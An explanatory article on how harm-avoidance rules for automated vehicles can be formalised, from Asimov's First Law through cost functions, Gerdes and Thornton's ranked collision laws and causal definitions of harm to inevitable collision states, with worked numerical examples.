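# Formal rules for avoiding harm in automated vehicles on public roads

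## The First Law and how an automated vehicle follows a rule

An automated vehicle is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Waymo's had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Automated vehicles can injure the pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers they share the road with, so their makers need an exact statement of what the software must do to avoid hurting people. A driving instructor can trust a learner to know what "be careful" means, but a programmer has to write something a computer can act on. A regulator or a court may also want to check later whether the car complied.

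Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several kinds of rules for avoiding harm in automated vehicles, including bans on collisions, duties not to cause a crash, ranked lists of rules, limits on risk and the legal standard of reasonable care. The most famous rule about machines and harm, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, comes from a short story.

### The First Law and its two duties

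Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), published in the magazine *Astounding*, set out three rules that engineers build into every robot's brain. The First Law is that "a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The First Law had already appeared alone in a 1941 Asimov story, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, and Asimov credited the editor John W. Campbell with formulating all three.

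The First Law combines two duties, the second much broader than the first. The first forbids a robot to injure a human, and a car can comply indefinitely by staying parked with its engine off. The second requires the robot to prevent harm, whoever or whatever causes it, so standing still may breach it. Taken literally, this duty would oblige a taxi to block the lane to shield a fallen cyclist from an oncoming lorry, and would oblige every other automated vehicle nearby to help if it could.

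Asimov separated the First Law's ban on injuring people from its inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), in which some robots have only the ban. Their owners had removed the inaction clause because robots kept destroying themselves to rescue workers from doses of radiation that did the workers no harm. Without the clause, a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. The drop alone injures nobody, and failing to catch the weight is only inaction. A car that followed only the ban would have the same loophole, because driving fast towards a pedestrian injures nobody as long as the car can still brake, and not braking is an omission. A usable ban on injuring people therefore has to govern a whole manoeuvre, including the braking.

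Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and he wanted machines with safeguards designed by engineers. But he also needed those safeguards to go wrong to create plots. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls the laws a literary device and quotes Asimov's remark that they contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply conflicts for new stories. In "Runaround" the wording of the laws is clear enough, and the problem is how strongly each one acts on the robot. Two engineers on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool surrounded by corrosive gas. Because the order is casual, the Second Law has a weak pull, while the makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect their investment. The two pulls balance at a certain distance from the pool, and the robot circles there for hours. Increasing the danger only changes where it circles.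 The deadlock breaks when one of the engineers walks out into the lethal sunlight and triggers the First Law, which neither of the others can outweigh.

Clarke also notes that a robot in these stories often cannot act without some risk to a person, so it has to judge how much risk is tolerable. In the earliest story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. If that counts as an injury, the First Law forbids both the rescue and standing by. Researchers have since programmed laboratory robots with versions of the law, but how it could apply to an automated car depends on how the car drives.

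### Sensing, planning and acting

Driving software has three main stages, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls sense, plan and act. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Suppose an automated car on a two-lane street comes up behind a parked delivery van that blocks its lane.

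Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Software compares the readings with a map to work out where the car is, then picks out objects and estimates the position and speed of each. Here it finds a stationary van and another car approaching in the opposite lane. The software then forecasts where everything will be over the next several seconds, a step that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats as a separate module. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's next path and speed, uses this forecast to compare stopping behind the van, pulling out across the centre line, and passing on the shoulder if the street has one. Finally, a controller converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

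A rule about harm has most of its effect at the planning stage, because the car still has alternatives then. It cannot correct sensing errors, so a rule to stop for pedestrians cannot protect a pedestrian the software has failed to detect. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the similar case of a misread traffic light, a small error that carries through the later stages and produces a dangerous path.

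Engineers can design a vehicle to apply the rule before, during or after it chooses a path. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that looks up the traffic rules for the scene and removes forbidden manoeuvres before planning, so the planner never evaluates overtaking in a no-passing zone. Other planners apply the rule while they calculate the path. A separate program can also check the finished path before the car follows it.

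Inspection afterwards has become more important because companies increasingly train neural networks to go straight from sensor data to driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Such a network has no separate planner where a programmer could write "do not cross the line". Its developers can reward wide safety margins during training, but this only makes them more likely.

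Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates paths and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. A 2026 Waymo post adds that the layer tests every proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Neither post lists the constraints, and Waymo describes the layer as AI-based too, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the check is a fixed rule.

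### Broken parts and bad decisions

A car can hurt someone because its brakes fail or because it pulls out when it should have waited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call protection against the first kind of danger functional safety and protection against the second nominal safety. Functional safety covers hardware failures and software bugs, and carmakers have an established standard for it, ISO 26262. Rules for avoiding harm belong to nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when all its parts work as designed.

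Recent recalls in the United States show the difference. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The remedy was new software. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

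A sound rule can also produce a bad decision if it is applied to wrong information. In January 2026, a month after the school-bus recall, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators. Waymo classes the car as Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means that within set areas or conditions it handles all the driving and nobody has to take over. It may still request advice, and whether it follows the rule then depends on whether that advice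 is correct.

### From a sentence to a formula

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic so that behaviour can be checked against it. "Leave enough room when passing a parked van" is too vague to check. "At every moment while the car is beside the van, the gap between them is at least one metre" is precise enough to write in symbols, as d(t) ≥ 1 for every time t during the pass, where d(t) is the gap in metres.

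Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One version, signal temporal logic, also scores how well a path complies. For the van, the score is the smallest value of d(t) − 1 during the pass. A car whose closest distance is 1.3 metres scores +0.3. If the closest distance is 0.8 metres, the score is −0.2, which is a violation. The planner described in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps such a score above a set minimum while it calculates the controls.

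Someone has to choose the one-metre figure and be ready to defend it, because traffic law tends to require only a "sufficient" distance and the logic does not supply a number. Manas and colleagues make this point about any threshold introduced when law is translated into formal rules.

Once the rule is a formula, the planner can treat it in either of two ways. A hard constraint is a condition the planner may never violate, whatever the gain: it discards every path that breaks the condition and chooses among the rest. A cost is a number the planner adds to a path for each undesirable feature, and the path with the lowest total wins. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple cost function for keeping to a lane smoothly:

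J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each matters. A larger C₂ makes the car steer gently instead of jerking the wheel, but lets it drift a little from its path.

Gerdes and Thornton simulated the blocked lane using a type of algorithm that also runs on real test cars. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, or crossing them carried a very high penalty, the simulated car braked behind the obstacle and stayed there. It broke no rule, but the car and obstacle together formed a bigger obstruction for everyone behind. When crossing a boundary carried a moderate penalty, the car went round the obstacle.

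Suppose a planner gives 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 20 for crossing the centre line and 2 for the extra steering. Passing the van adds up to 22 points and waiting two minutes for its driver adds up to 120, so the car passes. If crossing the line adds 500 points instead, the car waits. Now suppose the line penalty is 20 again, but the planner also has a hard constraint against collisions, and an oncoming car needs four seconds to go by. The planner rejects the immediate pass, however few points it has, and the best remaining plan is to wait four seconds and then pass, for 26 points.

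Gerdes and Thornton warn against replacing constraints with an enormous cost for collisions, because when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. Hard constraints can also fail. If the oncoming car swerves towards the van, there may be no path that satisfies every constraint, and a planner that accepts only such a path returns nothing. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the planner may violate at a high cost when no path satisfies everything. In the van example, the planner would require d(t) ≥ 1 − s, where s is a shortfall of zero or more, and add a heavily weighted penalty for s to the total cost. With a large enough weight, s stays at zero whenever a complying path exists and is otherwise as small as possible.

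### Duties and outcomes

Gerdes and Thornton compare hard constraints to deontological ethics, under which an act that violates a duty is wrong whatever its benefits. They compare cost functions to consequentialist ethics, under which the right act is the one with the best total outcome. The comparison is structural and limited, because many duties in philosophy concern intention, while a planner's constraint refers only to predicted positions and speeds.

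It does carry over some familiar objections. A planner that minimised total injury would need far more information than a car has about who is nearby and how badly a collision would hurt them. It could also penalise people for wearing helmets. In an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, which Gerdes and Thornton repeat, a car forced to hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one with a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. A planner based purely on duty also fails in the blocked lane, because strictly obeying the rules leaves the car stuck.

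They propose a mixture in which collision avoidance is a constraint and most traffic law is a cost. They argue that human drivers already treat traffic law roughly that way when they cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle. Similarly, in "Runaround", the Second and Third Laws act as costs that can cancel each other out, and the First Law acts as a constraint above both.

### Three tests for a rule

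Any rule for avoiding harm, however its authors justify it, has to pass three tests before a car can use it.

An automated vehicle can always keep a rule only if, in every situation the car may meet, at least one available action complies. A rule that another driver can force the car to break fails this test, and a programmer who adopts it anyway still has to decide what the car does when it cannot comply.

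A recording of the drive shows whether a car obeyed the one-metre rule. It is much harder to check compliance with "Do nothing that will ever lead to a crash", because a harmless-looking move may contribute to a crash much later, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a butterfly effect. Counting crashes is a poor substitute because it requires so much driving. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour of driving, where p is below one in ten. They prove that after 1/p hours the chance of having seen no such accident is still at least e⁻², about 14%. By their estimate, human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, and evidence that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles. Waymo has driven 200 million miles, far short of 30 billion, and on their argument the count must restart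 after any change to the planning software.

The remaining test of a rule is whether the car can still drive while following it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made this an explicit goal of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, their model of safe distances between vehicles, arguing that an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. A car can obey the rule "Never cross the centre line", and its compliance is easy to verify, but the rule leaves the car stuck behind the van until the van's driver comes back.

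## Programming the First Law, and rewriting it for vehicles

A car that followed the First Law literally might never leave home, so the law could immobilise it more completely than a ban on crossing the centre line. Before a planner can apply the law, someone has to replace its ordinary words with conditions on positions, speeds and predicted events. A few research groups have done this for small robots, and others have changed the law or redefined harm so that software could use it.

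### The First Law word by word

Even "injure", seemingly the clearest word in the law, causes problems when read literally. Sudden braking can give the people inside a car whiplash, so the law would forbid it even when the alternative is a collision, as Goodall points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). The law also forbids letting the collision happen, so the car has no lawful option. Goodall borrows a similar case from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in which a robot surgeon cannot make the first incision of a life-saving operation. In both cases, preventing a large injury requires causing a small one, and the law does not distinguish injuries by severity.

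A ban that ignores the size of a harm can also cause trouble in working software. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that had to respond to a fire at night. It could turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they needed the lights to see their way out. The programmers gave 10 points to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity. They also built in the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The program therefore ruled out the escape. The programmers had not foreseen this, and at first they could not agree on how to fix it. Braking that causes whiplash would not trigger the same ban, because the whiplash is a side effect and not the means of avoiding the crash.

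The First Law does not define "harm", which covers more than "injure". Clarke points to an Asimov story in which a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people whatever they want to hear. A programmer would have to decide whether a car harms a pedestrian by passing close enough to frighten them. Clarke also asks how a robot should weigh a probable small harm to one person against an unlikely but serious harm to another, and finds that Asimov's stories are inconsistent on this. Goodall suggests that a car following the law might refuse to shift into gear, since just leaving the driveway could lead to an injury.

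Even the term "human being" has to be defined before a robot can follow the First Law. Clarke notes that whoever builds the robot decides whom the law protects, because the builder supplies that definition. In a car, the definition is a classifier trained on sensor data. If the classifier labels a person crouching by the kerb as a bin, the car does not apply the law to that person.

The remaining words, "through inaction, allow", are the hardest to program. A moving car is never inactive in the ordinary sense, because its software sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes many times a second, and holding a steady speed is as much a choice as braking. Establishing that a car allowed an injury requires knowing what else it could have done and what would have happened then. The clause also sets no limit on the distance or likelihood of harm, so a parked car with its sensors on would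 have to monitor the whole street. Clarke notes that in the stories a robot with no power to prevent a harm is released from the duty, but a car's software would still have to determine that the car was powerless.

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", the First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction led robots to make needless rescues, and removing it allowed them to let a dropped weight fall on someone. A real program has since made needless rescues too.

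### Laboratory robots that followed the law

In 2014 Alan Winfield of UWE Bristol, with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, tested a version of the First Law on small wheeled robots. Winfield described the work in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). One robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which predicted the result of each action the robot could take next. Another robot stood in for a human and drove towards a "hole", a marked area that it could not sense. If the human was equally safe whatever the first robot did, that robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action with the least dangerous predicted outcome for the human.

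This rule avoids Goodall's whiplash problem because it scores how dangerous each outcome is. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the software scored outcomes from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous) and gave a collision 4. The robot could therefore bump into a person to keep them out of a hole. In practice it only had to get in the way, because the robot standing in for the person steered around obstacles automatically, and it succeeded in every run.

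The team then added a second proxy human, also heading for the hole, and timed the approach so that the robot would detect both at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66. According to Robohub, there was clearly time to reach one, so a robot that picked either and kept going should have made at least 33 rescues. Instead, it would start towards one, detect the other and turn back, which Winfield calls dithering. The software re-evaluated about 30 possible actions every half second, so it could reverse its choice that often. The researchers had left out any rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write it.

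Car planners also recalculate continually, and two pedestrians at similar risk could cause the same switching. A penalty for abandoning a manoeuvre already under way would reduce the switching. The First Law gives no basis for such a penalty, but without one the robot did worse than if it had ignored one of the two it was meant to protect from the start.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) repeated the rescue in *An architecture for ethical robots* and added Asimov's other two laws. They used two humanoid robots, one playing the human, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. In four experiments, the other robot avoided a dangerous spot, went there when ordered to, blocked the "human" from going there, and did so even when ordered to be elsewhere. To rank the laws, the program gave each robot a score that rose with its predicted distance from the danger. When the "human" was safe and had given no order, the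 program added the two scores. Otherwise, it ignored the robot's own score.

The robot could walk at 0.08 metres per second and the "human" at 0.03, so the robot had time to intercept it. A car can stop, steer away or sound its horn, but it has no gentle way to intercept a pedestrian. Putting itself in someone's path creates the danger the First Law is supposed to prevent.

Dennis and Fisher report that they and their colleagues tested a similar program using model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a program. The check covered all the ways two or three available tasks could compare under Asimov's laws. Whenever the program chose a task that broke the Third Law, every other task broke the First or Second. Dennis and Fisher add that this proves only that the program follows the ranking, not that people would want that ranking.

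All these robots knew where the danger was, and most of them could make a good guess at where the human was going. *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), a student project at the University of Bergen, simulated a robot that had no information about the human's destination. The robot and the human were on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, some of them filled with lava. The project defined "injure" as moving into the human's square, "allow harm" as letting the human step into lava, and "inaction" as not trying to stop them. The robot treated the human as being in low danger six squares from lava and in high danger at four or fewer, if they were facing it.

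The robot intercepted humans who were walking into the lava. The students then moved the human's goal so that the path ran safely past the danger, but the robot still tried to block the path, much like the unnecessary rescues in "Little Lost Robot". A larger danger distance produces more of these errors, while a smaller one leaves less time for a real rescue. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the blocking broke none of Asimov's laws, because losing one's freedom is not harm under any of them. A robot could obey the First Law by never letting its owner leave the house. Adding the Second Law would not help, since a robot that predicts danger has to disregard an order to stand aside.

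The simulation was simple and the paper gives no success rates, but cars routinely encounter the problem it exposes. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb may stop or step out, and a car that treats everyone near a kerb as in danger will keep braking for people who are only waiting.

### Gerdes and Thornton's three laws

Gerdes and Thornton avoid most of these difficulties by removing the word "harm" from the rule. The First Law assumes that a robot has a concept of harm and can tell which actions lead to it. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures before choosing which one to save. Gerdes and Thornton thought this ability would be much harder to build than the automated car itself. They suggested that a car should try to avoid collisions instead, since a collision is the most likely way for it to injure anyone. Minor injuries,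 such as a hand caught in a door, could remain the responsibility of the people involved, as they are today.

They also drop the duty to rescue. A car would be responsible for not starting a collision, and would never have to sacrifice itself in an accident that did not otherwise involve it. The taxi that had to shield a fallen cyclist from a lorry may now drive on. Their three laws, slightly shortened, are:

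1. An automated vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first law.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break the first or second law.

To follow these laws, the software only has to sort objects into three classes and predict where they will be. Gerdes and Thornton considered this possible with 2016 sensors, allowing for some classification errors. Their laws have no inaction clause, but they still close the falling-weight loophole because a planner applies them to the whole predicted path, including any failure to brake.

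Asimov's Second Law, on obedience, has no counterpart in the list. Gerdes and Thornton observe that every automated test vehicle they knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver. The driver could therefore overrule the software, which reverses Asimov's order of priority. They raise but do not answer the question of whether a car that predicts an imminent crash should hand control to a driver who may have been doing something else.

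### Enforcing the ranking with soft constraints

As long as a path without any collision exists, the three laws act as hard constraints and their order makes no difference. The order matters only when no such path exists. The planner then falls back on soft constraints, and the ranking comes from the size of their penalties. In symbols, it looks for the path with the lowest value of

J + W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + W₃s₃

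where J is the ordinary cost of the path, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ measure how far it intrudes, in metres, into the space of pedestrians and cyclists, of vehicles, and of other objects. The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ get smaller down the list.

Suppose the three penalties are 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100 points per metre. Braking would take the car 0.2 metres into a pedestrian's space, and swerving would take it 1 metre into a parked car. The penalty is 200,000 points for braking and 10,000 for swerving, so the planner swerves, as the first law requires.

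The ranking holds only if the weights are far enough apart. If the penalty per metre for entering a pedestrian's space were only ten times that for entering a vehicle's, the planner would choose a path 0.05 metres into the pedestrian's space over a path 1 metre into the parked car. Widening the gaps between the weights fixes this, but it also produces the huge differences in penalty that Gerdes and Thornton warn can make a planner's commands abrupt. A programmer can instead minimise the violations one law at a time, starting with the first, but this requires several calculations rather than the one needed for a weighted sum.

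Traffic law ranks below all three laws and is treated as a cost. The chapter's simulation of a blocked lane shows how this works when no collision is expected. The road has two lanes and a shoulder, and an obstacle fills the car's lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. In one version the car stays stuck. In two others it gets past, and those two differ only in the cost of crossing each boundary. The chapter does not give the weights, so the points in this table are invented, as they were in the earlier van example, with 120 for a two-minute wait and 2 for extra steering.

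| Cost of crossing each boundary | Pass on the left | Use the shoulder | Wait | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines 500 | 502 | 502 | 120 | Waits |
| Passing zone: centre line 20, shoulder line 60 | 22 | 62 | 120 | Passes on the left |
| No-passing zone: centre line 500, shoulder line 60 | 502 | 62 | 120 | Uses the shoulder |

In the passing zone, the ban on collisions still rules out the left-hand path whenever a car is approaching. This protection is weaker where the view ahead is poor, because the sensors may not detect an oncoming car in time. Gerdes and Thornton therefore keep a high penalty on crossing the centre line there, however long the delay. They would let the car use the shoulder if it is safe, either at speed or only after coming to a stop.

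### What the three laws leave out

The laws rank collisions by what the car hits, not by how badly anyone gets hurt. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a slight injury to a pedestrian might be less harmful to society than serious damage to property. They argue that people may accept some worse outcomes in return for a clear rule that puts human life first. That defence is weaker for the people in the car, whom the laws never mention. A concrete pillar belongs to the third class and an empty parked car to the second, so a car that cannot avoid both must hit the pillar, even at a speed that would kill its passengers.

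In an example from Goodall, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will probably end in a severe crash but might avoid a crash altogether. Driving off the bridge involves no pedestrian, cyclist or other vehicle, so it breaks the third law at most. Unless the programmer adds a separate constraint to keep the car on the road, the ranking of the laws favours the most destructive option over the moderate crash.

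A car can also cause harm without touching anyone. If it cuts in front of a cyclist who swerves and falls, it has still obeyed all three laws. Gerdes and Thornton mention in a footnote that an automated vehicle avoiding one accident might make a collision between others unavoidable. They suggest that communication between vehicles and suitable constraints could prevent this. But a cyclist doesn't send messages to the car, and a suitable constraint would have to account for how other people react to it. That would require much of the prediction that replacing "harm" with "collision" was meant to avoid.

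### An exact definition of harm

The opposite approach keeps the word "harm" and tries to define it well enough for a computer. Philosophers have found this difficult. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) think causal models make the problem manageable. Such a model describes a situation using variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. The paper adds a utility, a number for how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility, the level the person could normally expect.

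Their main example is an automated car on a highway that detects a stationary car in front of it. Bob, the driver, is entitled to ten seconds' warning before he has to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. The software steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the collision would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The default is 1. The definition then asks:

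1. Is Bob's outcome below the default? It is, because 0.5 is less than 1.
2. Did steering into the fence, as opposed to doing something else, cause this outcome instead of a better one?
3. Would the alternative really have left him at least as well off?

If the first two answers are yes, the car harmed Bob. If the third is yes as well, it *strictly* harmed him.

The answer to the second question depends on how a cause is defined. The usual test is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. Without the swerve, Bob would have hit the stationary car and ended up with 0, so by this test the swerve only helped him. Beckers and colleagues reject the test because it fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example they take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball strikes his body. The heart attack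 killed him, even though he would have died without it. Their definition of a cause therefore allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the act changes. If we keep the fact that Bob did not hit the stationary car and remove the swerve, he is unhurt. So the swerve caused his injury, and the answer to the second question is yes.

The third answer is no, because the collision would have happened without the swerve. The car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob objects that he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added to the model as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the third answer becomes yes. The definition makes it clear that the two sides disagree about which options the car had and how well Bob drives, but it does not settle the dispute.

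A ban on strict harm also handles Goodall's whiplash case, in which hard braking prevents a crash but injures the passenger's neck. The braking harms the passenger, because their neck would have been fine if the car had not braked and the crash had still not happened. It does not strictly harm them, because the crash would have been worse, so the ban permits it. If gentler braking would have prevented both the crash and the whiplash, braking hard was strictly harmful, which seems right.

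The default utility determines whether Asimov's inaction clause still applies. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who doesn't tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but merely fails to benefit him in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, a taxi that drives past an injured cyclist lying in the road does no harm if the default is the cyclist's present condition. If the default is good health, and stopping would have helped, driving on is harmful. The definition does not set the default, so it leaves open whether the car has the duty to rescue that Gerdes and Thornton deleted. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, but a car manufacturer would still need to choose a value and defend it.

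### Whether a planner could use it

To compare harms, a planner must measure them. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022; revised 2026) measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the better alternative's utility. If several alternatives count, the harm is the largest gap.

In Bob's case, a planner that minimised this measure of harm would be indifferent between a mild injury and a severe one. Hitting the fence leaves him with a utility of 0.5 when he might have had 1, so the harm is 0.5. Doing nothing leaves him at 0 when the only alternative, the fence, would have left him at 0.5, so the harm is again 0.5. If the fence injury were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 for the fence and 0.4 for doing nothing, and the planner would drive Bob into the stationary car. The fence scores badly because the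 formula compares it with Bob being uninjured, which neither action could achieve. The definition may reasonably describe what happened to Bob, but it is dangerous for a planner to minimise harm defined this way.

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and two colleagues criticise the measure on similar grounds. They call it "max harm" because it compares each outcome with the best one that any action and circumstances could have produced. They also object to the default utility, because under the formula a thief who takes money from a rich man and leaves him exactly at the default has done no harm.

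Their own definition measures an act's harm by how much worse off it leaves someone than a default *action* would have. The planner multiplies this harm by a chosen weight and subtracts it from the expected benefit. If doing nothing is the default in Bob's case, the fence causes no harm and brings a clear benefit, so the planner correctly picks it. The definition's weakness is that the default action can never count as harmful, whatever happens. Beckers and colleagues point out that if leaving patients untreated is the default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. The equivalent default for a car is staying parked.

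The choice of definition also changes how much harm is counted. Beckers and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. The first treatment harms 0% of patients by the default-action definition and 16% by Beckers and colleagues' definition, while the second harms 10% and 20% respectively. The first does less harm under both definitions, but a legal limit of 5% would allow it only under the default-action definition.

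*Quantifying Harm* includes a decision about driverless cars, but the manufacturer makes it in advance for every trip. A car can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. The utilities are 1 for a fast safe trip, 0.9 for a slow one and −1,000,000 for death. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the rule favors the slower car. Most people in the example still want the faster one. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating the probability of death as zero, as people tend to do with familiar risks.

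That is a poor rule for a fleet, though it may describe drivers accurately. Over two million trips, the faster setting causes one extra death, which the calculation leaves out. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that people can also exaggerate small risks. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how far a calculation of harm should copy such habits.

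Computing time is another obstacle. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act caused harm is intractable in general, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every case, but a planner's model might not be. Comparing each of 30 possible paths with the other 29 takes 870 comparisons. If the model has ten further facts that could each be held fixed or left free, the total is about 890,000, and with twenty it exceeds 900 million. The car would have to repeat this work for each person nearby every time it replans. Checking only what would have happened otherwise makes the problem much easier, but that test fails in the Batman example.

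The definition is less suited to driving than to investigating a crash afterwards. By then the outcome is known, a recording shows what the car did, and there is time to argue about the options and the default. If only one person is involved, a car could also obey a ban on strict harm while driving by choosing whatever is best for that person, except where two options are exactly tied. But if the car must hit one of two people, going straight strictly harms the first and swerving strictly harms the second, so every action breaks the rule.

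## Why no vehicle in traffic can guarantee zero collisions

A ban on collisions does not require a definition of harm, but a car cannot always obey it because another driver can make a crash unavoidable.

### The boxed-in car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They show that absolute safety is impossible by describing an automated car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with one vehicle close ahead, one close behind and one on each side. The car has no absolutely safe action because the driver on the left could drift across, and the car could not then move right, brake or accelerate without hitting another vehicle.

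A vehicle in traffic also has very little time to react. On a dry road, tyres can change a car's velocity by roughly 8 metres per second every second, in any direction. At that rate, a neighbouring car 1.5 metres away could close the gap in about 0.6 seconds.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that forbidding an automated car from getting boxed in "amounts to staying in the parking lot", because every highway with more than two lanes leads to this situation. Even in a parking lot, another driver could reverse into the car. Drivers are boxed in every day without incident because the drivers beside them stay in lane, but a guarantee of zero collisions would also have to hold if one of those drivers swerved into the car.

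### Inevitable collision states

A car can be certain to crash well before it touches anything. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) named this condition and defined it as a state in which a collision eventually happens whatever the car does next. A state includes the car's speed and direction as well as its position. To avoid every collision, a planner has to keep the car out of all these states.

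A car that could stop instantly could avoid any fixed obstacle it had not already hit. A real car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of LaValle's textbook on planning, illustrates this with a diagram in which the region in front of an obstacle where a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed.

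*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) says that to stay out of these states, a planner has to consider the vehicle's own dynamics, the future movement of everything around it, and a long enough period of time. In the paper's example of a robot on a straight line, the robot needs a distance of (v + w)²/2b if an object is approaching at speed w. For two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h, with b at 8 m/s², that is 48 metres, compared with 12 metres for a stationary object. Because the robot would still be hit if it only stopped, the formula assumes that it brakes, changes direction and backs away as fast as the object approaches, which no ordinary car could do at 50 km/h.

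A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can miss a collision that braking won't prevent. Suppose a car is doing 72 km/h, a stationary lorry is 20 metres away, and the planner checks only the next second. Under full braking the car would travel 16 metres in that second, so the planner finds no collision. But the car needs 25 metres to stop, and it hits the lorry 0.4 seconds later at about 32 km/h. Looking ahead as far as the car's stopping time is enough when all the objects are fixed, but Fraichard argues that in general no time limit is long enough when objects move.

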